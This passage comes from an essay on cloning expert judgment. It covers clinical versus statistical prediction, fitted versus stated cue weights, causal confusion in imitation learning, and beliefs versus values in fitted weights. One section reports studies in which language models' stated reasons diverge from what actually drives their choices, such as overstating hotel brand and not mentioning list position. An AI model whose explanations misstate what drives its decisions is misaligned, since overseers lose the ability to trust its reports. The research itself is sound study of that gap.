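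They recommend that clinicians set a high threshold for overruling a formula. In Meehl's example, the probability that Professor X will go to the movies is 0.84, or odds of about five to one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a new fact justifies predicting that he will stay home only if it is more than five times as common among similar people who stay home as among those who go. A hip cast easily meets this threshold. If a headache is only twice as common among those who stay home, it lowers the probability to 0.72, and the formula's prediction should stand. Anyone can also verify the cast, and nobody disputes its effect, whereas a parole board's impression that a prisoner has changed is hard to verify and its effect is open to dispute.

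In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe parole interviewers in Pennsylvania who had prisoners' records and also met the prisoners in person. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated at more than 0.06 with how parolees behaved over the next year, while a formula using three facts from the record had a correlation of 0.22.

A more direct test is to give experts the formula's answer and let them change it. When Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis, they were less accurate than the rule. In a 1986 experiment, Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people which of several baseball players had won a most valuable player award, and told them that the player whose team finished highest had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently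 because they used the rule less often. Both groups did worse than the rule alone. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers had tried this in only a few settings.

Dawes also ran an informal test on his own admissions committee at Oregon. The department planned to reject applicants below a cutoff on grades and test scores without reading their files. For one year, Dawes secretly passed along any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of these applicants, someone above the cutoff had a comparable strength.

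The best recent evidence comes from bail courts, where judges can override an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges evidently have useful knowledge that the algorithm lacks, but a court would have to check each judge's record to identify them.

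Medicine has some exceptions too. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which a critical care doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. The examination may have revealed valid signs that the system didn't include. This would fit Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that residual agreement was higher when judges had to find the cues themselves. However, a later version of the system, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which intensive care patients would survive.

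Researchers usually fitted these formulas to outcomes. A clone uses the expert's own weights, which may predict outcomes much less accurately, so overruling a clone could improve accuracy more often. The studies also measured only accuracy. Suppose the admissions officer makes allowances for applicants who have nursed a dying parent. A clone that isn't given this fact will reach different verdicts from hers, even if her exceptions don't improve her predictions. If she makes them because she thinks they are fair, the clone has also lost one of her values, and evidence about accuracy is no reason for her to abandon it.

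### Noticing and combining

Experts might be bad at overruling formulas because they notice the wrong things, or because they give too much or too little weight to what they notice. Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease helps distinguish these explanations. The pathologists could use anything visible in the slides, but their overall ratings didn't predict survival. A formula that combined the features they had coded predicted it modestly. All of the formula's information came from the pathologists, so they must have noticed something useful and then failed to use it in their overall ratings.

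*Making decisions from an interview* reports a similar result from a large database of structured interviews, in which a mechanical combination of ratings outperformed overall judgments. The ratings can even be impressionistic. Grove and Meehl recount a 1941 study of electroshock therapy in which a scale combined 30 variables from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff.

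Dawes and colleagues therefore suggest adding the expert's extra observations to the model instead of letting the expert overrule it. The analyst can include even a vague impression, such as how much an interviewer liked someone, as a cue and test whether it predicts anything. This works well for impressions that an expert forms in every case. It works less well for broken legs, because nobody thinks to add a column for a strange event until it has happened.

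### What omission does to the weights

Leaving out a cue that the expert uses regularly can do more than remove its influence. Suppose an admissions officer's scores follow this rule exactly, with both cues standardized:

score = 60 + 6 × grades + 4 × statement

The analyst never coded the second cue, the quality of the applicant's personal statement. If grades and statement quality correlate at r, a regression on grades alone gives grades a weight of 6 + 4r.

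| Correlation between grades and statement | Fitted weight for grades | Correlation of the clone's scores with the officer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.76 |

When the two cues are unrelated, the clone's weight for grades is correct and the statement's influence is lost. When they correlate at 0.5, the weight for grades includes some of the statement's influence. The clone matches the officer's scores more closely in this case, even though its weight for grades is wrong. It gives an applicant with poor grades (−1) and an outstanding statement (2) a score of 52, while the officer gives 62. Collecting more of her judgments would make the estimated weight of 8 more precise but would not correct it.

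A regression can also attribute the effect of an unseen fact to a cue that the officer ignores, as in Hoffman's example of the lenient colleges. Suppose the analyst adds the average income of each applicant's neighborhood, which correlates at 0.5 with the statement because richer families can pay for coaching. Grades are unrelated to both. The regression gives income a weight of 2, and the clone's correlation with the officer's scores rises from 0.83 to 0.88. The analyst seems to have good evidence that the officer favors rich neighborhoods, but she never looks at the address. If two applicants have the same grades and equally good statements, the clone will prefer the one from the richer neighborhood, even though the officer has no such preference.

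A broken leg is usually too rare to correlate much with anything, so its influence mostly disappears from the model. Misplaced credit is more of a problem when the expert regularly uses a cue that the model does not see.

Bail decisions suggest how much a case file can leave out. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) found that an algorithm given only the pixels of defendants' mug shots could account for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail. Some of that information is also in court records, since a photograph reveals things such as age and sex. But if judges respond to anything else in a face, the influence of those features will either be missing from a clone fitted to the records or appear as the influence of recorded facts correlated with them.

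Unrecorded facts also make it harder to check whether the judge was right. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that researchers can observe crimes only by defendants whom judges released. Two defendants might have identical files, but one comes to court with a supportive family and the other arrives drunk. The judge releases the first, who commits no crime, and jails the second. A model trained on the released defendants will treat files like these as safe and recommend releasing both. The Pennsylvania parole study has a similar weakness, because it followed only prisoners who got out. Angelova and colleagues designed their method to deal with this problem.

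### Causal confusion

AI researchers found a similar kind of misplaced credit when they cloned drivers and video game players. In the best-known example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a neural network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver that show the windshield and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until somebody brakes, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians. The network drives better if the dashboard is covered in the recordings, even though it then has less information.

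These recordings show the pedestrian, whereas the true cue was missing in the admissions example. But the training procedure selects inputs only by how well they predict the driver's actions, and the light predicts them very well.

In one experiment, researchers printed the previous action on the screen in recordings of the video game Pong. Networks given this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse in the game. The same paper discusses an experiment by other researchers in a realistic driving game, where giving a network the car's past positions improved its predictions of the expert's actions. That network drove only about half as far, however, and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, but the Pong networks showed the same pattern. Testing clones on held-out judgments, as Hammond did with his clinicians,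 can therefore make the worse of two clones look better.

De Haan and colleagues propose fixing this by training policies that rely on different sets of cues, then finding the right set by experiment. A researcher can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, or let each policy act and see how well it performs. An analyst could do something similar in admissions by changing the address in a file and asking the officer to score it again.

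Later researchers have looked for methods that need less help from the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method for correcting clones that mostly repeat the expert's last action, using only the recordings. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), training randomly hides whole objects in the image so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting conditions to work out which inputs to hide, though they applied this only to two simple control tasks.

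None of these methods can restore a cue that the clone never receives. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) cites earlier work which found that copying an expert does not necessarily produce good results when the expert and the learner have different sensory inputs. Reward models fitted to preferences between pairs of behaviors can also go wrong. In experiments on three robot tasks described in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), such models picked up the wrong causes of reward, even with large numbers of comparisons.

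### When the clone reads the whole file

Current AI models can take the personal statement and the photograph as input, so the analyst no longer has to decide in advance what to code. They can also handle many broken-leg cases, in which a rare fact changes the prediction. A language model can predict that a man in a hip cast will stay home even if none of the past cases mentions a cast, because its training data include a lot about hip casts.

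But that knowledge comes from the model's general training, not from the expert. This makes no difference for Professor X, because everybody agrees about what a cast does. Suppose instead that an applicant's grades fell in the year her mother died. Admissions officers could reasonably disagree about how much allowance to make for that. If the officer being modeled has never scored a similar file, the model may well give a sensible answer, but we'd have little reason to think the officer would give the same one.

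Giving the model the whole file can also recreate the brake-light problem. Suppose the officer writes "invite for interview" on the files she likes. A clone trained on her old files could match her scores very closely by relying on that note, which new files won't have. To prevent this, someone has to work out what was in each file before she decided.

Other facts never enter the file. The officer may have heard a referee hesitate on the phone, or she may have known him for 20 years and learned to discount his praise. A recording would preserve the hesitation, and an AI agent could call referees itself. But if the old files contain only the scores she gave afterward, they don't show which applicants she called referees about, or why.

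## Do the weights experts state match the weights fitted to their judgments?

The analyst could also ask the admissions officer what matters to her. If her answer matched the fitted weights, that would be a second reason to trust them. Researchers began making this comparison in the 1960s, and for decades most concluded that people describe their own policies badly. Some recent studies have found much better self-knowledge, partly because they measure it differently.

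### Comparing two sets of weights

To get *stated weights*, researchers often ask a judge to divide 100 points among the cues. Suppose the officer gives 40 points to grades, 30 to the test and 30 to references. Her fitted weights are 6, 2 and 5, with each cue measured in standard deviations. Rescaled to add up to 100, they are about 46, 15 and 38. She is right that grades matter most, but her stated weight for the test is about twice its fitted weight.

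How closely the expert's stated weights match her fitted weights depends on how they are compared. The two sets of weights correlate at 0.69 for the three cues. But if the cues are uncorrelated, applicant scores from a model using her stated weights correlate at 0.96 with her clone's. A correlation between weights also ignores how evenly she spreads them. If she had stated 37, 28 and 35, the correlation would be almost exactly 1, even though those weights are much more equal than her fitted ones.

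Researchers can also correlate the weights across people, one cue at a time, which is a harder test. Suppose one officer's fitted weights are 60, 30 and 10, another's are 50, 30 and 20, and both officers state 55, 30 and 15. Each officer's stated weights correlate at over 0.99 with her own fitted weights, because both know that the first cue matters most. But their stated weights are identical, so they don't show how the two policies differ.

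### Doctors who claim to use more cues

In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that judges overestimate the weight they give to minor cues and underestimate their reliance on a few major ones. A well-known 1972 paper by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, is weak support for this. They asked readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of the method because their sample and cases were limited.

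Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), asked 35 British family doctors how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients, described by 13 cues. Afterward, the doctors rated from 0 to 10 how much each cue had influenced their decisions, and said whether it had made them more or less likely to prescribe. The table compares their ratings of seven cues with the standardized regression weights fitted to their judgments. A negative number means the cue made doctors less likely to prescribe.

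| Cue | Doctors who said it influenced them (of 34) | Median rating | Doctors with a significant fitted weight (of 33) | Average fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 9 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 7 | 22 | 0.15 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 6 | 16 | 0.17 |
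| Smoking | 30 | −3.5 | 14 | −0.09 |
| Occupation | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.03 |

Of the 13 cues, the average doctor reported using 9.9 but had statistically significant weights for only 4.2. Most of the errors were claims to have used a cue that the doctor had not used. When doctors said they had ignored a cue, they usually had.

Counting significant weights exaggerates the mismatch, as it did with the livestock judges. If the doctors were about as consistent as the average judge in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, a weight had to be larger than about 0.11 to count as significant. The average weight for family history was 0.06, and no doctor had a significantly negative one, so many doctors probably gave it a little weight. But the typical doctor rated family history 7 and cholesterol 9, even though the average fitted weight for family history was less than a sixth of that for cholesterol. The doctors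 also rated family history and diabetes equally, although diabetes affected their decisions much more.

### Evidence that people know their own weights

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tried an easier test, in which they showed each participant a set of fitted policies and asked them to pick out their own. Participants often could, in experiments published in 1989 and 1992, the second in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. This result shows that people know something about their policies that they may fail to express when dividing up points, but they needn't know every weight. A doctor who knows only that he is reluctant to treat smokers could pick out his own policy if few of the other doctors' policies showed the same reluctance.

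In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 family doctors did a similar task and also tried to pick out the weights they had stated. They were no better at this than at picking out their fitted weights. So a doctor who fails to recognize a fitted policy may just find it hard to recognize any policy presented as a list of numbers.

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from people choosing things for themselves. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that varied on nine attributes, then report the weights they had used. Within each person, stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of movies. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists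 to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed 0.32.

About half of the participants in the homes studies relied on a single attribute, so they could get a near-perfect correlation just by naming it. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people state their weights accurately by remembering their choices and inferring what they cared about. They showed each of a new group of participants all of one earlier participant's choices and paid them for guessing that person's weights accurately. The guessers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for movies, so the choosers evidently had information that an outsider couldn't get from the choices. However, the researchers had told the choosers at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which an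 admissions officer may never have done.

The participants were worse at describing how they combined the attributes. A full weighted sum best described only 40% of them, and the rest used shortcuts, such as deciding by one attribute. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% by chance. A statement like "I only look at references if the grades are decent" may therefore be less reliable than a statement that grades matter most. Earlier studies usually assumed that everyone used a weighted sum, so they may have scored some accurate descriptions as mistakes.

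### Unstable fitted weights

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes these studies as comparing two attempts to recover a judge's policy, one by the researcher, who infers it statistically, and one by the judge, who describes it. A mismatch can therefore come from errors in the researcher's version as well as the judge's, particularly because very different weights can fit the same judgments almost equally well.

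Random error in the fitted weights also produces the classic pattern. Suppose an officer gives ten uncorrelated cues equal weight and her consistency is 0.80, so each cue's true standardized weight is 0.25. If an analyst fits a regression to 50 of her judgments, the largest fitted weight will typically be about 0.40 and the smallest about 0.10. The analyst would wrongly conclude that she relies on a few cues and overrates the rest, even though she correctly says that she treats them all alike.

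Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, measured how stable both kinds of weights are. They had 239 people choose among three hypothetical homes 14 times, and then divide 100 percentage points among six attributes. The participants repeated both tasks a day or two later with different homes. Across people, the fitted weights from the two sessions correlated at 0.47 on average, while the stated weights correlated at 0.76. Within the first session, stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.54.

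The standard correction for unreliable measures divides their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

0.54 / √(0.47 × 0.76) = 0.90

This corrected figure is probably too high, because some people's preferences may really have changed overnight. Cash and Oppenheimer estimated that the fitted weights would have correlated at 0.75 if everyone had applied the first session's preferences perfectly in the second. Using 0.75 instead of 0.47 lowers the corrected figure to 0.72. With either value, unreliability accounts for a good part of the mismatch.

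Predictions of new choices support this. In the session used for fitting, the fitted weights predicted 93% of choices and the stated weights 82%. When the researchers used the first session's weights to predict the second session's choices, the figures were 84% and 82%, so the fitted weights' advantage fell from 11 percentage points to 2. Both sets of predictions used the participants' choices to determine which levels of each attribute they liked best, so the stated weights' accuracy depended partly on those choices.

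The same researchers drew a more pessimistic conclusion about school choice in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024). Across four studies, the average correlations between stated and fitted weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of cases. Parents showed the same limitations as other people. These studies also used 14 choices per person, so unstable fitted weights probably account for some of this disagreement.

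But instability is a poor explanation for the doctors' results, because each doctor judged 130 patients and the researchers kept the correlations between cues below 0.20. Random errors also tend to cancel in an average over 33 doctors, yet cholesterol's average weight was more than six times that of family history.

### A vital cue with no weight

An expert and a regression may also mean different things by "important". A standardized weight depends on how much the cue varies in the cases used for fitting:

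standardized weight = effect of one unit of the cue × (standard deviation of the cue / standard deviation of the judgments)

Suppose an officer deducts 30 points from any applicant without a bachelor's degree. Everything else in the files makes her scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that variation is unrelated to having a degree. The table shows the standardized weight of the degree in different pools of applicants.

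| Applicants without a degree | Standard deviation of the cue | Standardized weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| None | 0 | cannot be estimated |

The officer applies the same rule in every row. If she says the degree is her most important requirement, she is right about her policy. But if the university has already removed everyone without a degree, the regression gives the degree no weight, because every applicant she saw had one.

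The doctors' cholesterol figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. Every imaginary patient had a level between 6.5 and 8.0 millimoles per liter. If the levels had been spread evenly between 5.0 and 8.0, and a given difference in cholesterol had affected the doctors' judgments as much as before, cholesterol's average weight would have been about 0.62 instead of 0.38, and every other weight would have fallen by about 15%.

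The same problem affects the fitted weights in Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, although they aren't regression weights. The researchers estimated how much each person liked every level of an attribute. The attribute's weight was the difference in liking between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of the sum of these differences for all the attributes. If the difference for commuting time is 2 and the others add up to 8, commuting gets 20%. If adding a three-hour commute to the options doubled the difference for commuting, its weight would rise to 33%, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

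Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by telling people which range to consider. The interviewer in the doctors' study described both ends of each cue's range and asked only about the decisions the doctor had just made. The narrow range of cholesterol levels should have reduced cholesterol's fitted weight, but cholesterol dominated the fitted weights. Family history covered its full range, from no affected relatives to an affected close relative, so a restricted range can't explain its low weight.

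### Attention and respectable answers

In a second experiment, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* recorded which cues 30 doctors chose to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. Their choices resembled their ratings of each cue's influence but not the fitted weights. The researchers suggested that doctors may know how much attention they pay to a cue rather than how much it changes their decisions.

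A doctor who checks every patient's family history could reasonably call it important, even if it rarely changes the prescription. An expert's attention to a cue can also be a sign of a configural influence that a linear model misses, as when the officer checks whether each letter writer knows the student.

Some people may also give the answer they think they should give. Brookhouse, Guion and Doherty identified this social desirability bias in 1986 as one source of the gap between stated and fitted weights. An officer might overstate her reliance on research experience and not mention that she prefers applicants from famous colleges. But the British doctors were frank about their less flattering policies. Nineteen of the 34 said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and some asked why they should help people who were unwilling to help themselves. Smoking had a significant negative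 weight in the regressions for only 11 of 33 doctors, so some doctors may have claimed a harsher policy than they had.

Evans and colleagues thought the doctors knew which risk factors were medically relevant but found it too difficult to weigh them all for each patient. This explanation fits the results for family history and arteriosclerosis better than bias does, and it would mean that the stated weights partly describe the doctors' medical knowledge rather than their actual judgments. It would also help explain why people choosing a home did better, since they only had to report their own preferences and many used very few attributes.

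### Language models that report their weights

Researchers have to infer a person's true weights from judgments, but they can train a language model to use weights they chose in advance. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 agents who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth, who always chose between condos. Each agent had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each agent, without including the weights in the training data.

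Each model was, in effect, a clone of 100 invented experts. A regression on the models' new choices recovered weights that correlated with the experts' true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. So the models had learned the policies fairly well, though the experts' perfect consistency made this easier.

The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute when choosing on an agent's behalf. The answers correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have used common sense, since an agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and they couldn't see their earlier choices, because each question came in a new conversation. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

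Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with decisions for new agents, where the models used whatever preferences they already attributed to such characters. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the weights could be positive or negative. Reports with every direction right but sizes chosen at random would still correlate at 0.75 with weights drawn this way. The correlations before training therefore suggest that the models' reports were often wrong even about whether an attribute counted for or against an option. After training, the reports may have been accurate about the sizes too, but a correlation of 0.75 isn't enough to show that.

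*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) nevertheless calls this the most carefully controlled positive result on the subject. The result doesn't settle whether the models inspect their own workings, because, as the researchers note, training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself that way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) offers some evidence that models have special access to themselves, using a comparison similar to the one between choosers and observers. After training, models explained their own internal processes better than other models could, even when the other model was more capable.

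A model can also learn a policy long before it can describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate self-reports appeared much later in training than good decisions, and quite suddenly. An analyst who asks a newly trained clone for its weights might therefore get an inaccurate answer even though the clone judges well.

Newer language models seem to be better at stating the weights they give to factors in their judgments, without special training. *Worth the Weight* gave models and 436 people the home-buying task that Cash and Oppenheimer had used. GPT-4o's stated weights were less accurate than people's, but those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate.

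Other tests still find many mismatches. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each described by four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the attribute a model named had the largest effect in the regression only 61% of the time. This measure is strict, since naming the second of two almost equally influential attributes counts as a mistake. The models weren't naming attributes at random, though, since they almost never named an irrelevant one, such as the thickness of a label's border, when the researchers included it.

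In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the models' stated reasons broadly matched the influences on their hotel choices, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. The exceptions resemble those found in people. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for 2% of the total influence on the models' choices. A hotel's position in the list had about twice as much influence as brand, but the models mentioned it in less than 1% of their reasons. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings favored the ones on the right and denied that position had affected them.

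*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) is a benchmark that directly tests for the gap Evans and colleagues suspected in their doctors between knowing that a cue is relevant and using it. The researchers gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it supported. Then they swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

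| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All five models could nearly always identify the more reliable source, but reliability determined every choice one model made and had no effect on another's choices. An analyst therefore can't infer a cue's weight from a model's ability to identify the cue. The benchmark didn't collect stated weights, so it can't show whether Qwen3.8-27B would have claimed to use the records.

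The weights also changed with the wording of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts for an older model, Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 26 percentage points. Organizing the facts in a list made no further difference, but adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. For a smaller model in the same family, swapping the records had little effect under any of these conditions, although the rule did make its judgments depend more on whether two reports came from the same original evidence.

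## Are fitted weights the expert's values?

Suppose an analyst has fitted a model to plenty of the admissions officer's judgments and left out no cues, and her stated weights match the fitted ones: 6 for grades, 2 for the test and 5 for references. These numbers still aren't a list of what she values. She probably cares about test scores only because she thinks they indicate something else, such as how good an applicant's research will be.

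### Beliefs and values in one number

A fitted weight combines a belief about what a cue indicates with the value the person places on it. If the cue bears on several outcomes, their contributions add up:

fitted weight = Σ (believed effect of the cue on an outcome × value of that outcome)

The formula holds if the officer forecasts each outcome with a weighted sum of the cues, multiplies each forecast by how much she values that outcome, and adds the results. It also covers cues she values for themselves. If she thinks good grades deserve a reward whatever they lead to, then good grades count as an outcome, and the effect of grades on that outcome is 1.

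People with very different values can have the same weights. Both officers in the table care about the quality of students' research and whether students finish the degree. Each weight is the sum of two products, the first for research and the second for completion.

| | Officer who mainly values research | Officer who mainly values completion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of research quality | 10 | 5 |
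| Value of finishing the degree | 5 | 10 |
| Weight for grades | 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 6 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 |
| Weight for the test | 0.2 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 2 | 0.4 × 5 + 0 × 10 = 2 |
| Weight for references | 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 |

The officers also disagree about how well the test predicts research and how well references predict completion. These disagreements exactly cancel the difference in their values, so their clones are the same equation. Collecting more judgments wouldn't help, because it would only make the three weights more precise, and the analyst needs to work out six beliefs and two values from them.

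If the analyst knew an officer's beliefs, he could calculate the officer's values from the fitted weights. In the first column, the test has an effect of 0.2 on research and none on completion, so a weight of 2 means the officer values research at 10. The weight for grades then gives a value of 5 for completion, and the analyst can use the weight for references to check the result.

The formula also casts doubt on the earlier criticism that the admissions officer overrates references. That criticism came from comparing her weights, in the lens model, with the best weights for predicting research. But if she is also trying to admit students who will finish, and references predict finishing, then part of the extra weight she gives them serves that second aim and is not a mistake.

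### Two doctors

Two doctors rate patients' priority for a scarce treatment. Age and the ratings are both standardized, and both doctors have a fitted weight of −0.4 for age. The first doctor thinks older patients are less likely to survive the treatment. The second thinks age makes no difference to survival, but that young people have a stronger claim because they have had less of their lives. If both place a value of 0.8 on survival, their weights might arise like this:

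first doctor: −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4

second doctor: 0 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.4 = −0.4

The second doctor puts a value of 0.4 on a patient's being younger, and the −1 is the effect of age on that.

Then a new treatment arrives for which age doesn't affect survival, and both doctors know this. The first doctor's weight becomes 0, while the second's stays at −0.4. A clone of either doctor still uses −0.4, and you can't tell from the equation which doctor it came from. If the standard deviation of age is 15 years, the clone will rate a 70-year-old 0.8 points below an otherwise identical 40-year-old, even though the first doctor would now rate them the same.

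A fitted weight doesn't even show the sign of the expert's value. Another doctor might believe age lowers survival steeply, which contributes −0.75 × 0.8 = −0.6, but also think older patients deserve some preference after a lifetime of paying for the health system, which contributes +0.2. Her weight is also −0.4, but for the new treatment it would become +0.2.

People use the same cue for different reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Some counted a patient's past drinking because it might predict how well the patient would look after the new kidney. Others held patients accountable for ignoring warnings about their health. Ten years of sobriety should largely satisfy the first group but not necessarily the second. Participants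 also variously treated time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, a measure of how long someone had suffered, or a place in a queue that others ought to respect.

Most of those who favored younger patients expected them to benefit more, and one said that they have a "lot more life to live". Someone who reasons this way would still favor the young under the new treatment, because a survivor aged 40 can expect more years than a survivor aged 70. To predict how the weight will change, an analyst would have to know whether the person cares about patients surviving the treatment or about the years of life they gain.

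### The Denver bullet study

Hammond and Adelman kept beliefs separate from values in the Denver ammunition dispute by asking policymakers what a bullet should do and ballistics experts what each bullet would do. The police chief had proposed hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact, and critics such as the American Civil Liberties Union called them outlawed "dum-dum" bullets. As Dawes recounts, each side argued for or against particular bullets and found ballistics experts to support it. Choosing a bullet requires both predicting what it will do and judging what it ought to do, so the officials and the experts were each doing part of the other's job without the expertise for it.

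The experts rated each bullet on three things, based on the policymakers' aims: the chance that a person hit in the torso couldn't shoot back, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. With equal weights for the three, the highest-scoring bullet was less likely to injure people than the one the chief had proposed.

A model fitted to the police chief's rankings of the bullets would have mixed his beliefs about ballistics with his priorities. The Denver method kept the two separate, so the city could correct a rating if later tests proved it wrong without changing the priorities. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Adelman later concluded from such projects that policymakers should be responsible for the value judgments and technical experts for the factual ones, and that an explicit method should combine them.

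The study shows that people can agree on a decision after separating the facts from the values, even if they never agree on the values. It is weaker evidence that researchers can measure the values, because the researchers themselves suggested the equal weights. The equal weights weren't neutral, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Harm therefore effectively received two-thirds of the weight and stopping power one-third. If the policymakers had listed harm as a single aim, equal weights would have given it half, so choosing the list of aims was already a value judgment.

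The usual objection to dividing the work this way is that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues for abandoning the ideal of value-free science, including for experts who advise on policy. A ballistics expert with limited test data has to decide how readily to rate a bullet as dangerous, and the answer may reasonably depend on whether missing a danger is worse than exaggerating one. Somebody also has to decide which injuries count as serious.

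In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (1981), Mazur, Marino and Becker reply that the separation doesn't have to be complete. Factual statements can safely contain values that all sides share or that are too subtle to affect the decision. Mazur tried this out as a referee in a dispute over high-voltage power lines, with Marino and Becker as the critics. The critics first claimed that the lines' electric fields were "likely" to cause "biological effects", which the lines' defenders called too vague to test. The critics then proposed that people exposed for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in measures such as growth, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four defenders found this specific enough to disagree with. But the defenders later refused to debate the factual claims in public, partly because the publicity might help the critics.

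I find this reply convincing for a dispute like Denver's, where roughly separating facts from values was enough to find a bullet that everyone accepted. It helps less with cloning, because a single expert supplies both. People's values can also influence their beliefs, so an official who detests a bullet may sincerely overestimate the harm it does.

### When the expert may be reasoning badly

Suppose the first doctor learns that age doesn't affect survival under the new treatment, but keeps rating older patients lower. She may value youth without realizing it, or she may be following an old habit that serves none of her aims. The formula for a fitted weight leaves out the second possibility because it assumes she turns her beliefs and values into ratings without error.

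Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's skills and biases. The resulting policy π is what the person would do in every situation:

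p(R) = π

An observer can't infer the reward function R from the policy π alone, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This holds because a planner could produce π regardless of what the person wants. The table applies this to the admissions officer, and every row predicts the same scores.

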